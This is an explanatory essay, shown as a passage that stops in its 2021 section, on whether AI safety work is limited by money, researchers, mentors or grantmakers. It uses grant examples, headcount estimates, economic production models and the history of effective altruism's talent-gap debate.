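# Is AI safety short of money, researchers, mentors or grantmakers?

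## How money becomes AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether because a system acts against human intentions or because people misuse it. Donations pay for much of this work. The people who give, direct and spend those donations disagree about what holds the field back. Some say it lacks money, while others say it lacks skilled researchers, mentors (experienced people who can supervise newcomers) or grantmakers (staff who find and judge projects to fund). Donors' views on this question affect how they give, and the disagreement is easier to follow if you know how a donation becomes finished work.

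### The work and who does it

Technical research is the best-known part of AI safety work. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers training methods meant to give AI systems safe goals, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and interpretability, or working out from a model's internals how it reaches its decisions. It also covers evaluation, in which researchers test a model to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. Policy work deals with safety rules inside companies, auditing standards, liability law, control over computing power and treaties. Advocates campaign for such rules, lately with a lot of money. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described AI safety political action committees, which raise money to influence American elections, as a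 major funding force in the midterm campaign. Some organisations train newcomers, mostly through fellowships, which are paid programmes of some weeks or months in which people do AI safety work under a mentor.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their safety teams from revenue and investment. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR rely far more on grants, and university groups combine grants with public research money. Governments also employ safety staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before release and awards grants. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

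### One grant, from donor to finished work

Some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to their side project, which became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), now one of the field's best-known fellowships. Hazell (2026) retells the story in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, an account of two and a half years in the job.

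Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the foundation has no staff of its own, so somebody else has to find recipients before the couple can give. Open Philanthropy still does this for them, but it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it was also advising a growing number of other donors. Legally, it mostly recommends grants, and Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that other entities, most commonly Good Ventures, award them.

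Donors can also fund AI safety work through other organisations. Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and runs its own AI programme. The Long-Term Future Fund accepts applications year-round and tends to make small grants, many of them to individuals. It also covers risks to humanity's long-run future besides AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recruits temporary evaluators for each round of grants.

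Grantmakers can change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. Hazell describes a grantmaker reading the proposal, investigating the people and the plan, and writing a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. The grantmaker may also ask for a larger budget for one strand of work and a smaller one for another, tie the second half of the money to milestones, or suggest a hire the applicant had not considered. Some grants begin without a proposal. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from a team leader at Coefficient Giving, describes identifying a gap in the field, looking for a founder who could fill it and helping that person start. This is active grantmaking, and it takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewing old grants.

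Once funded, an organisation still has to find people to do the work. The MATS 1.0 cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. To grow, MATS needed staff to run the programme, fellows good enough to admit, and senior researchers willing to guide them. In summer 2022 it had about six mentors for 31 fellows, according to a reader's comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. The programme produces research and also leads to careers in the field. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Donations have therefore helped to staff employers that do not depend on donations.

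The funder's own chief executive, Alexander Berger, chose this success story, and Hazell acknowledges that many of the other wins are too sensitive to publish. The 80 per cent figure doesn't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. The case shows how a small grant can grow into something large, but not how often that happens.

The same route shows where the rival diagnoses part ways:

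| Link | What has to happen | Scarce input | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to grantmaker | Somebody commits a budget | Money | A project meets the funder's standard after the budget has run out |
| Grantmaker to organisation | Staff find, investigate and shape a project | Grantmakers' time | A good proposal waits in a queue while the money sits in an account |
| Organisation to new hire | The organisation fills a post | Skilled researchers | A paid post stays empty after hundreds of applications |
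| New hire to finished work | Someone experienced picks problems and catches mistakes | Mentors | Able newcomers have nobody to guide them |

Founders and computing power can also run short, and a shortage of one input can cause a shortage of another. Hazell argues that donors give more when they can see capable people to vet the projects. If so, hiring grantmakers brings in money. Muehlhauser says that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time searching. A grant to a fellowship takes time to produce researchers, and longer to produce mentors.

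### Terms that the argument turns on

Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models has interviewed two engineers it would gladly hire but cannot pay. It is funding-constrained, because more money would let it do more good work immediately. If it instead has the money for both salaries, but none of its 300 applicants meets its standard, it is talent-constrained. That depends on the standard the organisation chose. With a lower one, it would fill the vacancies, but people could then dispute whether the new staff were worth hiring.

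An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could use well on top of what it already expects to receive. If a nonprofit expects $2 million next year and could use $2.6 million well, its room is $600,000. Once another funder promises that $600,000, the nonprofit has no room left, so a figure from spring may be out of date by autumn.

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. If a funder scores proposals by the good it expects from each dollar and sets its bar at 10, it will turn down a useful project that scores 8 because it expects to find a better use for the money, now or later.

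Absorptive capacity is the amount a whole field can spend in a given period before the value of another dollar falls below a stated level. If donors will accept nothing under 5 on the same scale, and only the first $600 million spent in a year clears that level, absorptive capacity is $600 million a year. If the donors agree to accept 3, capacity rises even though nobody in the field has changed what they do. An estimate that leaves out the level or the period therefore means very little.

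An exchange under Muehlhauser's appeal shows why these distinctions matter. One commenter, who has sometimes served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could not see how Coefficient Giving might be desperate for grantmakers while good organisations lacked money, and named five that could take an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. (Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.) Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates well can still have a gap in its budget:

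- The group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- The extra spending would do some good, though less per dollar than the funding bar requires.
- The group has acquired new room for more funding since its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every recipient every few months.
- The group is in the queue for a renewal or an expansion, and nobody has time to look at it soon.

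Only the last two cases are shortages of grantmakers. A group that wants independence from its largest funder is short of money from other sources. More grantmakers would not help a group below the bar unless they found that the earlier judgement was wrong. Muehlhauser, who was recruiting at the time, gave no figures for how common each case is. Without them, an unfilled budget at a good organisation is weak evidence of any particular shortage.

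### How many people work on AI safety

The usual figures for the size of the field come from Stephen McAleese, who has counted it twice. For the 2022 count, McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, and added independent researchers found through their posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work. Two people at half-time counted as one. This gave 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558, and 86 non-technical ones, with a range from 41 to 203. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100, or 400 in total. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), an estimate by 80,000 Hours, also gives about 400. McAleese's count was one of the three estimates that 80,000 Hours averaged, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two figures were independent.

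The second count, in September 2025, gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, 1,100 in all. Some of that rise is real growth, but some is because McAleese had found more organisations and broadened the non-technical category. In 2022 that category counted researchers, but by 2025 it also included campaigners such as Pause AI and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator.

In spring 2026 a commenter under Muehlhauser's appeal extended the trend to about 1,400 full-time workers. Growth between McAleese's two totals was roughly 40 per cent a year, and eight months at that rate would raise 1,100 to about 1,400. But McAleese's own fitted growth rates were lower, at 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest, and would give a little under 1,300. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting figure.

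A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replying in a personal capacity, thought 1,400 was probably too low, because McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics who do relevant work without belonging to a safety organisation. Entries in McAleese's 2025 list partly support this. It gave the AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, half of what the institute itself now reports. It listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a member put the real number nearer 18. The list also overcounts. One research organisation appeared twice, and a member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25, guessed that only about a quarter of its work bore on advanced AI. The undercounting still looks larger, because whole categories of people are missing, while the overcounts are confined to particular entries.

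Much of the dispute over how many people work on AI safety is about who counts, so better data would not settle it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer, is on 80,000 Hours' list of safety techniques, but companies also use it to make nearly every leading model fit to sell. An engineer who works on it full-time could count as one safety worker or as none. The same problem arises with a professor who studies why image classifiers fail, or a policy institute where a few people out of dozens work on extreme risks. In 2022 one reader applied a stricter definition to McAleese's non-technical list and cut the total from 93 to about 55. 80,000 Hours uses looser boundaries in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which refers to "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges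 from AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looked at how the AI companies staff their safety work and guessed that the people doing it might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred.

Who pays these people matters more than their total number for working out what the field lacks. On McAleese's 2025 lists, at least a fifth worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or a government body, and the true share is higher if the lists undercount company staff. These employers don't need a grantmaker's approval to hire, but they compete with nonprofits for the same researchers. A headcount also leaves out people who could do the work but have no post. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker made this point, saying that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded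 them, which no one has counted, rather than with the number already in the field.

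## What it means for one input to be the bottleneck

If money can substitute for much of the work of experienced researchers, a shortage of researchers only slows a field down. Otherwise, money beyond some point achieves nothing. People who disagree about AI safety's bottleneck often disagree about how well money can substitute for researchers, but don't say so. Some simple models make this disagreement more precise.

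### Three models of output

Suppose finished work depends on a yearly budget, M, and the number of experienced researchers, T. Real fields need more than these two inputs, and the figures below are only illustrations.

In the simplest model, the inputs combine in fixed proportions. Each researcher costs $0.3 million a year, and output is the number of researchers at work. With 150 researchers and $60 million, the field could pay 200 people but has only 150. It spends $45 million and leaves $15 million unused, so more money would add no research. With only $30 million, the field can pay 100 people, and 50 capable researchers have no post. Money is then the bottleneck, because another $0.3 million would buy a year of research, while another researcher would also have no post.

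This is a fair description of a small organisation over a few months. It fits a whole field less well, because money can usually help even when no more researchers are available, for example by paying for computing power, engineers to run experiments, or an office manager who frees a researcher from paperwork.

The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics, allows for this. Its simplest version is Y = M^0.5 × T^0.5, where Y is output, M is the budget and T is the number of researchers. More of either input always raises output, and a 10 per cent increase in either raises it by about 5 per cent. At $60 million and 150 researchers, an extra $6 million therefore raises output as much as 15 extra researchers, so one more researcher is worth $0.4 million. In general, one more researcher is worth M/T. If the budget grows to $600 million and the field still has 150 researchers, one more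 is worth $4 million.

Output only roughly triples when the budget grows tenfold, and the last dollar then adds about a third of what it used to. So a field can be very short of researchers and still have good uses for money. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* likewise argues that bottlenecks are a matter of degree, and that donations usually remain valuable even where a particular skill is scarcest. An organisation can also be short of both money and people, or have enough of both but lack management or a good plan.

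Both models are special cases of the constant-elasticity function:

Y = (q × M^ρ + (1 − q) × T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here q is the weight on money, and ρ (rho), which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Sempere (2021) used a function of this kind in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* to study how a movement should divide its money and labour over time. The dollar value of one more researcher is (1 − q)/q × (M/T)^(1 − ρ). If the budget grows tenfold while the number of researchers stays the same, that value grows by a factor of 10^(1 − ρ).

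| ρ | How the inputs combine | Dollar value of one more researcher after a tenfold rise in money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Good substitutes | About 3 times higher |
| Close to 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 10 times higher |
| −1 | Poor substitutes | 100 times higher |
| Towards minus infinity | Fixed proportions | Rises without limit |

Someone who thinks engineers and computing power are enough for most of the research is assuming a ρ near 1, while someone who thinks progress depends on the judgement of a few dozen people is assuming a ρ well below 0. They could agree about how much money and how many researchers the field has and still disagree about what an extra $100 million would do.

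### Does "the bottleneck" mean anything?

The shadow price of an input is the gain in output from one more unit of it. In the fixed-proportions example with $60 million, money has a shadow price of zero, and a researcher has a shadow price of one researcher-year. The $0.4 million and $4 million above are the shadow price of a researcher divided by that of a dollar.

Economists need shadow prices when the price people pay is a poor guide to scarcity. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives the example of a ceiling on interest rates, which makes the official rate meaningless as a measure of how scarce credit is. Nonprofit salaries can mislead in the same way. If an organisation pays a researcher $150,000 because that is what nonprofits usually pay, we can infer little from the salary about whether one more such person would be worth $0.4 million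 or $4 million to the field.

Some people think the idea of a single bottleneck in AI safety is confused. On a production line where every item passes through every machine, the slowest machine sets the pace, and speeding up the others achieves nothing. In AI safety, by contrast, adding either money or people gets more work done. Funders also choose how to divide their money between research and training, and a sensible funder keeps moving money to whichever does more good. If funders do this well, the last dollar spent on a training fellowship does about as much good as the last dollar spent on research salaries, so there is no bottleneck left for a donor to find.

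This is a good argument about dollars, but it doesn't apply to people. Take the field with $600 million and 150 researchers, and suppose it costs a total of $4 million to find and train one more. Spending is then in balance, because a researcher is worth exactly what it costs to produce one, and donors gain nothing by shifting money towards training. But an able researcher who arrives already trained brings the field $4 million of value, which is more than most people could ever donate. So the bottleneck matters to someone choosing a career, even though a donor could reasonably ignore it. 80,000 Hours sometimes defines an organisation as talent-constrained if people who could take an important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning money to donate.

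There are also reasons to doubt that funders can keep their spending in balance:

- Training takes years, so the number of researchers today depends on what funders expected several years ago. If money then arrives faster than they expected, people will be scarce for a while whatever funders do now.
- Many projects are indivisible. A new organisation needs a director, someone to lead the research and enough money for its first year or two. A funder with a third of that can't buy a third of the organisation.
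- Nobody can buy certain people quickly. No sum will produce, by next spring, a researcher with ten years' experience who doesn't already exist.

These can keep marginal returns unequal for years, especially if money keeps growing faster than the supply of people. Still, the objection is useful, because anyone who claims to have found a bottleneck should be able to say what is stopping funders from removing it by spending more.

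### Is a talent shortage a money shortage in disguise?

Money pays for salaries, training and recruiters, so perhaps an organisation that can't find staff isn't paying enough. Economists have long worried about this. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether there was a shortage of scientists and engineers, and in what sense a shortage could exist. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* applies supply and demand to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied AI safety with donors and staff. It attributes staff shortages to uncompetitive pay. On this view, an organisation should call itself talent-constrained only if it offers competitive pay and still can't hire the people it needs.

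Higher pay can help, but it may be a very expensive way to get one more person. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that offers 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh, and raises everyone else's pay to match out of fairness. If the existing staff started on $0.3 million each, the new researcher's salary is $0.33 million and the ten raises total $0.3 million, so the hire costs $0.63 million. If it took a 50 per cent raise to attract that person, the hire would cost $1.95 million.

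Whether that is too much depends on how much money the field has. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a researcher is worth $0.4 million when the field has $60 million, so neither raise makes sense. If the field has $600 million, a researcher is worth $4 million and both raises are well worth their cost. The objection therefore gets stronger as the field gets richer, provided that higher pay brings in more researchers.

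Higher salaries might not add researchers to the field. If one safety nonprofit outbids another, a researcher changes employers and the field's total stays the same. Some candidates care so much about the mission that they would apply at 60 per cent of the market rate, so offering 90 per cent doesn't bring in any more of them. Others have debts or relatives to support and can't afford to work for 60 per cent, so low pay does exclude some good people. Higher salaries can also attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons, which matters more in research than in work that a manager can easily check.

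Funding for fellowships faces a different problem, because training newcomers also takes experienced researchers' time. Recruitment works similarly in Sempere's model, where a movement gains new members by combining money with existing members' time, and money alone recruits nobody. The people who can teach newcomers are mostly the people whose research the field is short of, so training more researchers for later means getting less research done now.

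That trade can be well worth making, so a claim about which input is the bottleneck should specify a time period. In the fixed-proportions example, the field has 150 researchers and $15 million idle. This year the idle money adds nothing to output. But if training an experienced researcher takes $1 million and three years, and the field uses the idle money to start training 15 people this year and another 15 next year, it will have 180 researchers in the fifth year, and $60 million is enough to pay them all. The field therefore has too little talent and too much money over one year, but over five years it needs that money, provided someone spends it on training at the start.

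In a field whose budget keeps growing, hiring may never catch up with demand. Arrow and Capron (1959) modelled this kind of shortage among engineers and scientists in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*. If demand keeps rising and pay takes time to adjust, employers have unfilled posts year after year, even as pay rises. Shortages can also end quickly. 80,000 Hours reported that some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

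### How much money a field can absorb

The best projects get money first, so the value of one more dollar falls as a field spends more in a given year. The field's absorptive capacity is the amount of spending that year, M, at which the value of another dollar, v(M), equals the funding bar, b.

The idea comes from the economics of foreign aid. *Absorptive Capacity* (Adler 1965) defines a country's absorptive capacity as the amount it can invest at an acceptable rate of return, given its supply of skilled workers and whatever else the investment requires. Adler thought an absolute limit was unlikely, because it would mean that beyond some amount the country had no investments left with a positive return. A country can absorb more if investors accept a lower return, or if it gets more skilled workers, which raises the return at each level of investment. AI safety funders have the same two options.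 They can accept weaker projects immediately, though the extra money will do less good, or they can train mentors, which makes additional funding more useful but takes longer.

People also use the term for slow payment, where donors commit money but it takes a long time to go out. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a review for the British government, separates this from falling returns. A funder with too few staff can pay out slowly even when the field has many projects above the bar. That delay reflects a shortage of grantmaking capacity and doesn't show where the curve meets the line.

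People often assume that returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same gain. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposed this for research and other areas made up of many different problems, and a companion essay by Cotton-Barratt explained the reasoning. Suppose the difficulty of problems varies enormously, with roughly as many that cost about $10 million to solve as cost about $1 million. Suppose also that the harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that people solve the easy ones first. Then solving the $10 million problems brings the same total benefit as solving the $1 million problems, at ten times the cost.

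If total benefit is k × ln(z), where z is the total spent so far and k is a constant, another dollar adds k/z. Once ten times as much has been spent, another dollar adds a tenth as much.

Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, extra resources would be half as valuable after 2,000 units of work as after 1,000. When people worked on all the problems at once, the value of extra resources fell by a factor of only 1.4, because people had begun to run out of problems and could concentrate on those left. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, much closer to the predicted 2.

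The assumption fails when a field is near its beginning or end, when one discovery matters far more than all the others, or when the easiest problems are also the most valuable. AI safety may meet any of these conditions except being near its end. The field is young, a single working alignment method could matter more than hundreds of smaller results, and nobody knows whether the important problems are the hard ones.

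It is also a mistake to apply the rule to a sudden jump in annual spending, because z is the running total. Suppose a field has spent $500 million in its history and its budget rises from $100 million a year to $1 billion. After one year at the new rate it has spent $1.5 billion, three times as much as before, so by this reasoning a dollar is worth a third of what it was. The tenfold rule fits annual budgets only when they have been growing at a steady rate, because the running total then grows in step with them, as Cotton-Barratt shows. A sudden jump does have other drawbacks, but they come from the shortage of people, not from running out of easy problems.

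Other curves fall more gently. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* works with curves on which the value of a dollar is proportional to M^(−η), where a higher η (eta) means faster decline. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default but used 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health. The choice makes a large difference to absorptive capacity:

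| Curve | Value of a dollar when M is ten times larger | Absorptive capacity if the bar is halved |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 (GiveWell) | 42% | 6.3 times larger |
| η = 0.5 (Cobb-Douglas, researchers fixed) | 32% | 4 times larger |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 10% | 2 times larger |
| Fixed proportions, once researchers run out | 0% | No change |

In a comment under the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards logarithmic returns for research breakthroughs, but thought returns to research funding might diminish more slowly, because a funder who advertises will find plenty of mediocre research to pay for. If so, AI safety could absorb much more money if funders set a low bar than if they set a high one.

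### Signs of each shortage

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly. Surveys that ask organisations what a recent hire is worth come closest, but 80,000 Hours warns that an organisation may value its existing staff highly and still not want to recruit, because recruiting is slow and risky. Santos and Hani look for four other signs that skills are holding an economy back:

- Employers pay a large premium for skilled workers.
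- Investment or growth picks up when the supply of skills improves.
- Firms go to some trouble to get around the shortage.
- Industries that need few skilled workers do better than industries that need many.

AI safety has rough equivalents, though most of them have more than one explanation:

| Shortage | What people would see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders refuse proposals they think good because the budget has run out | The proposals fall just below the bar, and the refusal letter is polite |
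| Grantmakers | Budgets go unspent while applications wait in a queue | The funder is deliberately saving money for later |
| Researchers | Posts stay unfilled for months and pay rises | AI companies have pushed up pay, or the employer's standard is needlessly high |
| Mentors | A fellowship leaves places empty although it has applicants it would like to admit | The fellowship has run out of money or desks |

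Signs of a shortage are more informative in combination. A queue of good proposals suggests a lack of money if the funder has run out, and a lack of grantmakers if it still has plenty. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, and would rather have had enough people to do both. This is better evidence of a staff shortage than a long queue alone, because the funder gave up something it wanted.

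Having many applicants doesn't show that a field has enough talent. 80,000 Hours puts typical acceptance rates for jobs at 1 to 10 per cent, so an employer that accepted three times as many of its applicants would still reject most of them. Santos and Hani describe a similar puzzle in countries where graduates earn high wages but many are unemployed. They suggest that the graduates' skills may be poor, or that something is keeping able people away from the jobs that need them. If AI safety has both high pay and many rejected applicants, attracting more applicants may not help much. It would be better to find out which skills are missing, or whether employers are overlooking people who have them.

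The most convincing way to identify the bottleneck is to change the supply of one input and see what happens. If a funder's budget doubles and it quickly finds twice as many projects that meet the same standard, money was the bottleneck. If most of the new money is still unspent a year later, something else was. The answer may not last, because an input is scarce only relative to the others. In the fixed-proportions example, 50 more researchers would use up the idle $15 million, and after that the field would be short of money again.

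## How the diagnosis changed from 2015 to 2025

In 2012 few people in effective altruism worried about having too much money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalled in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020) that the organisation's staff started on about £15,000 a year. By 2015 he was arguing that the movement lacked talent more than money. In 2021 he thought the surplus of money had grown, and in January 2025 he was pointing donors towards AI safety projects that the largest funder wouldn't pay for.

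Some of these changes happened because new funding arrived or disappeared, and others because people looked more closely at what organisations meant when they said they lacked talent. Until about 2023, most of the debate was about effective altruism as a whole, with AI safety as one cause among several, so much of the early evidence applies to AI safety only indirectly.

### The 2015 case for talent gaps

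Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year in 2015, but it expected to give away as much as $8 billion eventually. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Todd noted that a 5 per cent return on $8 billion is $400 million a year, so the fund would never run down unless spending rose well above that. He also expected donations from people who were earning to give (taking well-paid jobs in order to donate) to rise roughly tenfold within a couple of years. The number of people who could do the work was not about to grow on a similar scale.

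To judge how short of talent a cause was, Todd suggested asking its leaders how they would trade extra money against extra hires.

AI safety was one of the examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Two university centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had won large grants but might not be able to fill all their posts. Todd knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety research but thought there weren't enough good researchers. He thought higher salaries wouldn't help much because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested.

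The $1 million is the best evidence here. Open Philanthropy, with billions behind it, went through the available proposals and ran out of good ones almost immediately. But it judged them by its own standards, and they came from a field that had barely begun to pay people. Todd also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem. More applicants wouldn't have persuaded them, but convincing research might have.

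Todd was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants reached $200–300 million a year by 2017. Giving across the movement grew more slowly than the 2015 forecast for earning to give. Todd later estimated that this giving rose from perhaps $160 million in 2015 to about $420 million in early 2020.

### What organisations would give up to keep a hire

80,000 Hours put Todd's test to leaders of effective altruism organisations in 2017 and 2018, mostly at an annual leaders' meeting in Oakland. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) covered 38 people, and the *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) covered 37. The respondents included staff of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and several AI safety groups, and three each year came from 80,000 Hours itself.

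In 2017, respondents said how much compensation they would have needed if a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years. In 2018, they instead imagined that the person had to stop work for three years, which is a slightly different loss.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for a senior hire | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median for a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
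| Average rating as talent-constrained (0 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average rating as funding-constrained (0 to 4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The junior roles included research assistants, events organisers and web developers. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who answered the question about senior hires named $10 million or more. That year, 18 people answered a separate question specifically about AI safety. The median respondent thought Open Philanthropy should pay $2.5 million to add one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit.

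Other answers from 2017 make the imbalance look much smaller. The median organisation thought it would do 28 per cent more good with twice the funding, and 40 per cent more with twice as many applicants of the same quality. A different group of 20 people at the same meeting guessed how much more good a well-informed donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million. Their median answer was 4.5 times as much. In the Cobb-Douglas example, tenfold funding with a fixed number of researchers roughly triples output. So even people who thought talent was the main shortage expected very large donations to be useful.

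Respondents gave different reasons for not raising salaries, even though hires were considered so valuable. One thought a 50 per cent rise might bring in 10 per cent more hires but add about 30 per cent to total costs, including raises for existing staff. Another said the right people "just don't really exist." A third respondent thought plenty of people could eventually do the jobs, but that the difficulty was the work of training them and coming to trust them.

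Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the organisations weren't behaving as if the figures were true. 80,000 Hours conceded in its first reply, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), that these organisations were hiring gradually and sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified. A commenter under *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) called this the "EA talent paradox".

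By May 2019 80,000 Hours was advising people not to use the numbers in career decisions. 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gave four possible explanations for them:

- The answers might simply be wrong. Most people had spent a couple of minutes on them, and it's easier to picture losing a colleague than to think of good uses for $3 million.
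- The person hired might be far better than the next candidate.
- An organisation that can always raise more money has little use for another donation, so it would want an enormous one in exchange for anybody.
- A recent hire has already been through an expensive selection process, which the employer would have to repeat.

The second explanation resolves much of the paradox. Suppose that managing any new employee takes $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. An organisation could be desperate to keep the first and reasonably reject the last, who is only a third less productive.

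The third matters more to donors. An organisation with all the money it can use may honestly value its staff at a huge sum, but a donor can give to one that needs the money. The surveys therefore suggest that some established organisations had little use for extra money in 2018, which is a much narrower finding than a shortage of talent across the movement.

### From talent to particular skills, and then to vetting

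*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (February 2019) describes how its pseudonymous author, a medical graduate, applied for 20 positions without getting an offer. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. The applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work. The author took the effective altruism movement's message to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", but added that nobody had literally said this. Most of the positions were in research, grantmaking and movement-building, so the account doesn't show how hard it was to get a technical AI safety job.

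One of the rejections came from Open Philanthropy, which soon published its own account of the hiring round. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the mission. Open Philanthropy gave 12 people a three-month trial and hired five people, one of them without a trial. Staff usually couldn't tell whether a trialist would fit until about two months in. Much of the work was new, so they had few training materials and no finished examples to show. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people they turned away could have excelled there.

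This is unusually good evidence, because employers rarely say that they rejected people they might have wanted. Open Philanthropy had strong applicants but too few ways to test them and put them to work. More applicants would have made testing them even harder.

Open Philanthropy deliberately held its grants roughly level after 2017 while it took stock and built up its staff, so money can't explain why opinion was changing in these years. The meaning of "talent" did change. 80,000 Hours wrote in November 2018 that causes are short of specific skills and rarely of talent in general. Its surveys had already shown that demand varied by skill. Software engineers and web developers were in demand in 2016 but near the bottom of the list a year later. In 2018 the leaders surveyed most often asked for people with experience in operations (running an organisation's offices, budgets and hiring), and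 philosophers came last for the second year running.

If the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of rejected applicants, something else had to be stopping the money from reaching those people. *EA is vetting-constrained* (Alfrink, 2019) argued that there were too few grantmakers to check new projects, so they held back or funded established organisations that needed less checking. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have used the money to hire people, and knew at least five of the founders personally. One of these organisations had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then December, then after the holidays, and had still not replied by March.

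Alfrink admitted that the grantmakers might have high standards, and asked them to respond. Their replies support only part of the argument. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work to build the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund had accepted about a quarter of them, and about half were clearly below its standards. The manager thought the real need was for mentoring and for seeking out projects, and said a year later that this was still true.

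An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought Alfrink was roughly right, but that "vetting" was too narrow a word. In the grantmaker's view, funders had already made the easy grants, and the remaining proposals needed more work because the plan was vague, the team was inexperienced or incomplete, or the project had the wrong goal. A third commenter thought the scarcest input was the time of senior specialists, because grantmakers had to consult them about ambitious AI safety proposals and they were busy with their own research.

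So long queues of applications weren't universal, and nobody had measured how many good projects were going without money. But the people replying had found that spending more would take a lot of experienced people's time. By 2020 people were proposing more causes. Agarwalla's *Collection of constraints in EA* (2020) gathered posts that blamed poor coordination, weak personal networks and a reluctance to take risks, as well as vetting.

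### The surplus of 2021

Then much more money became available. Technology shares rose steeply, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange set up in 2019, planned to give away much of their fortune. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd compared the movement's money with its membership, using figures he warned were extremely rough. Donors had committed about $46 billion, a sum that had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and membership had grown by 10 to 20 per cent a year between 2018 and 2020. Donors were giving away only about 1 per cent of the committed money each year.

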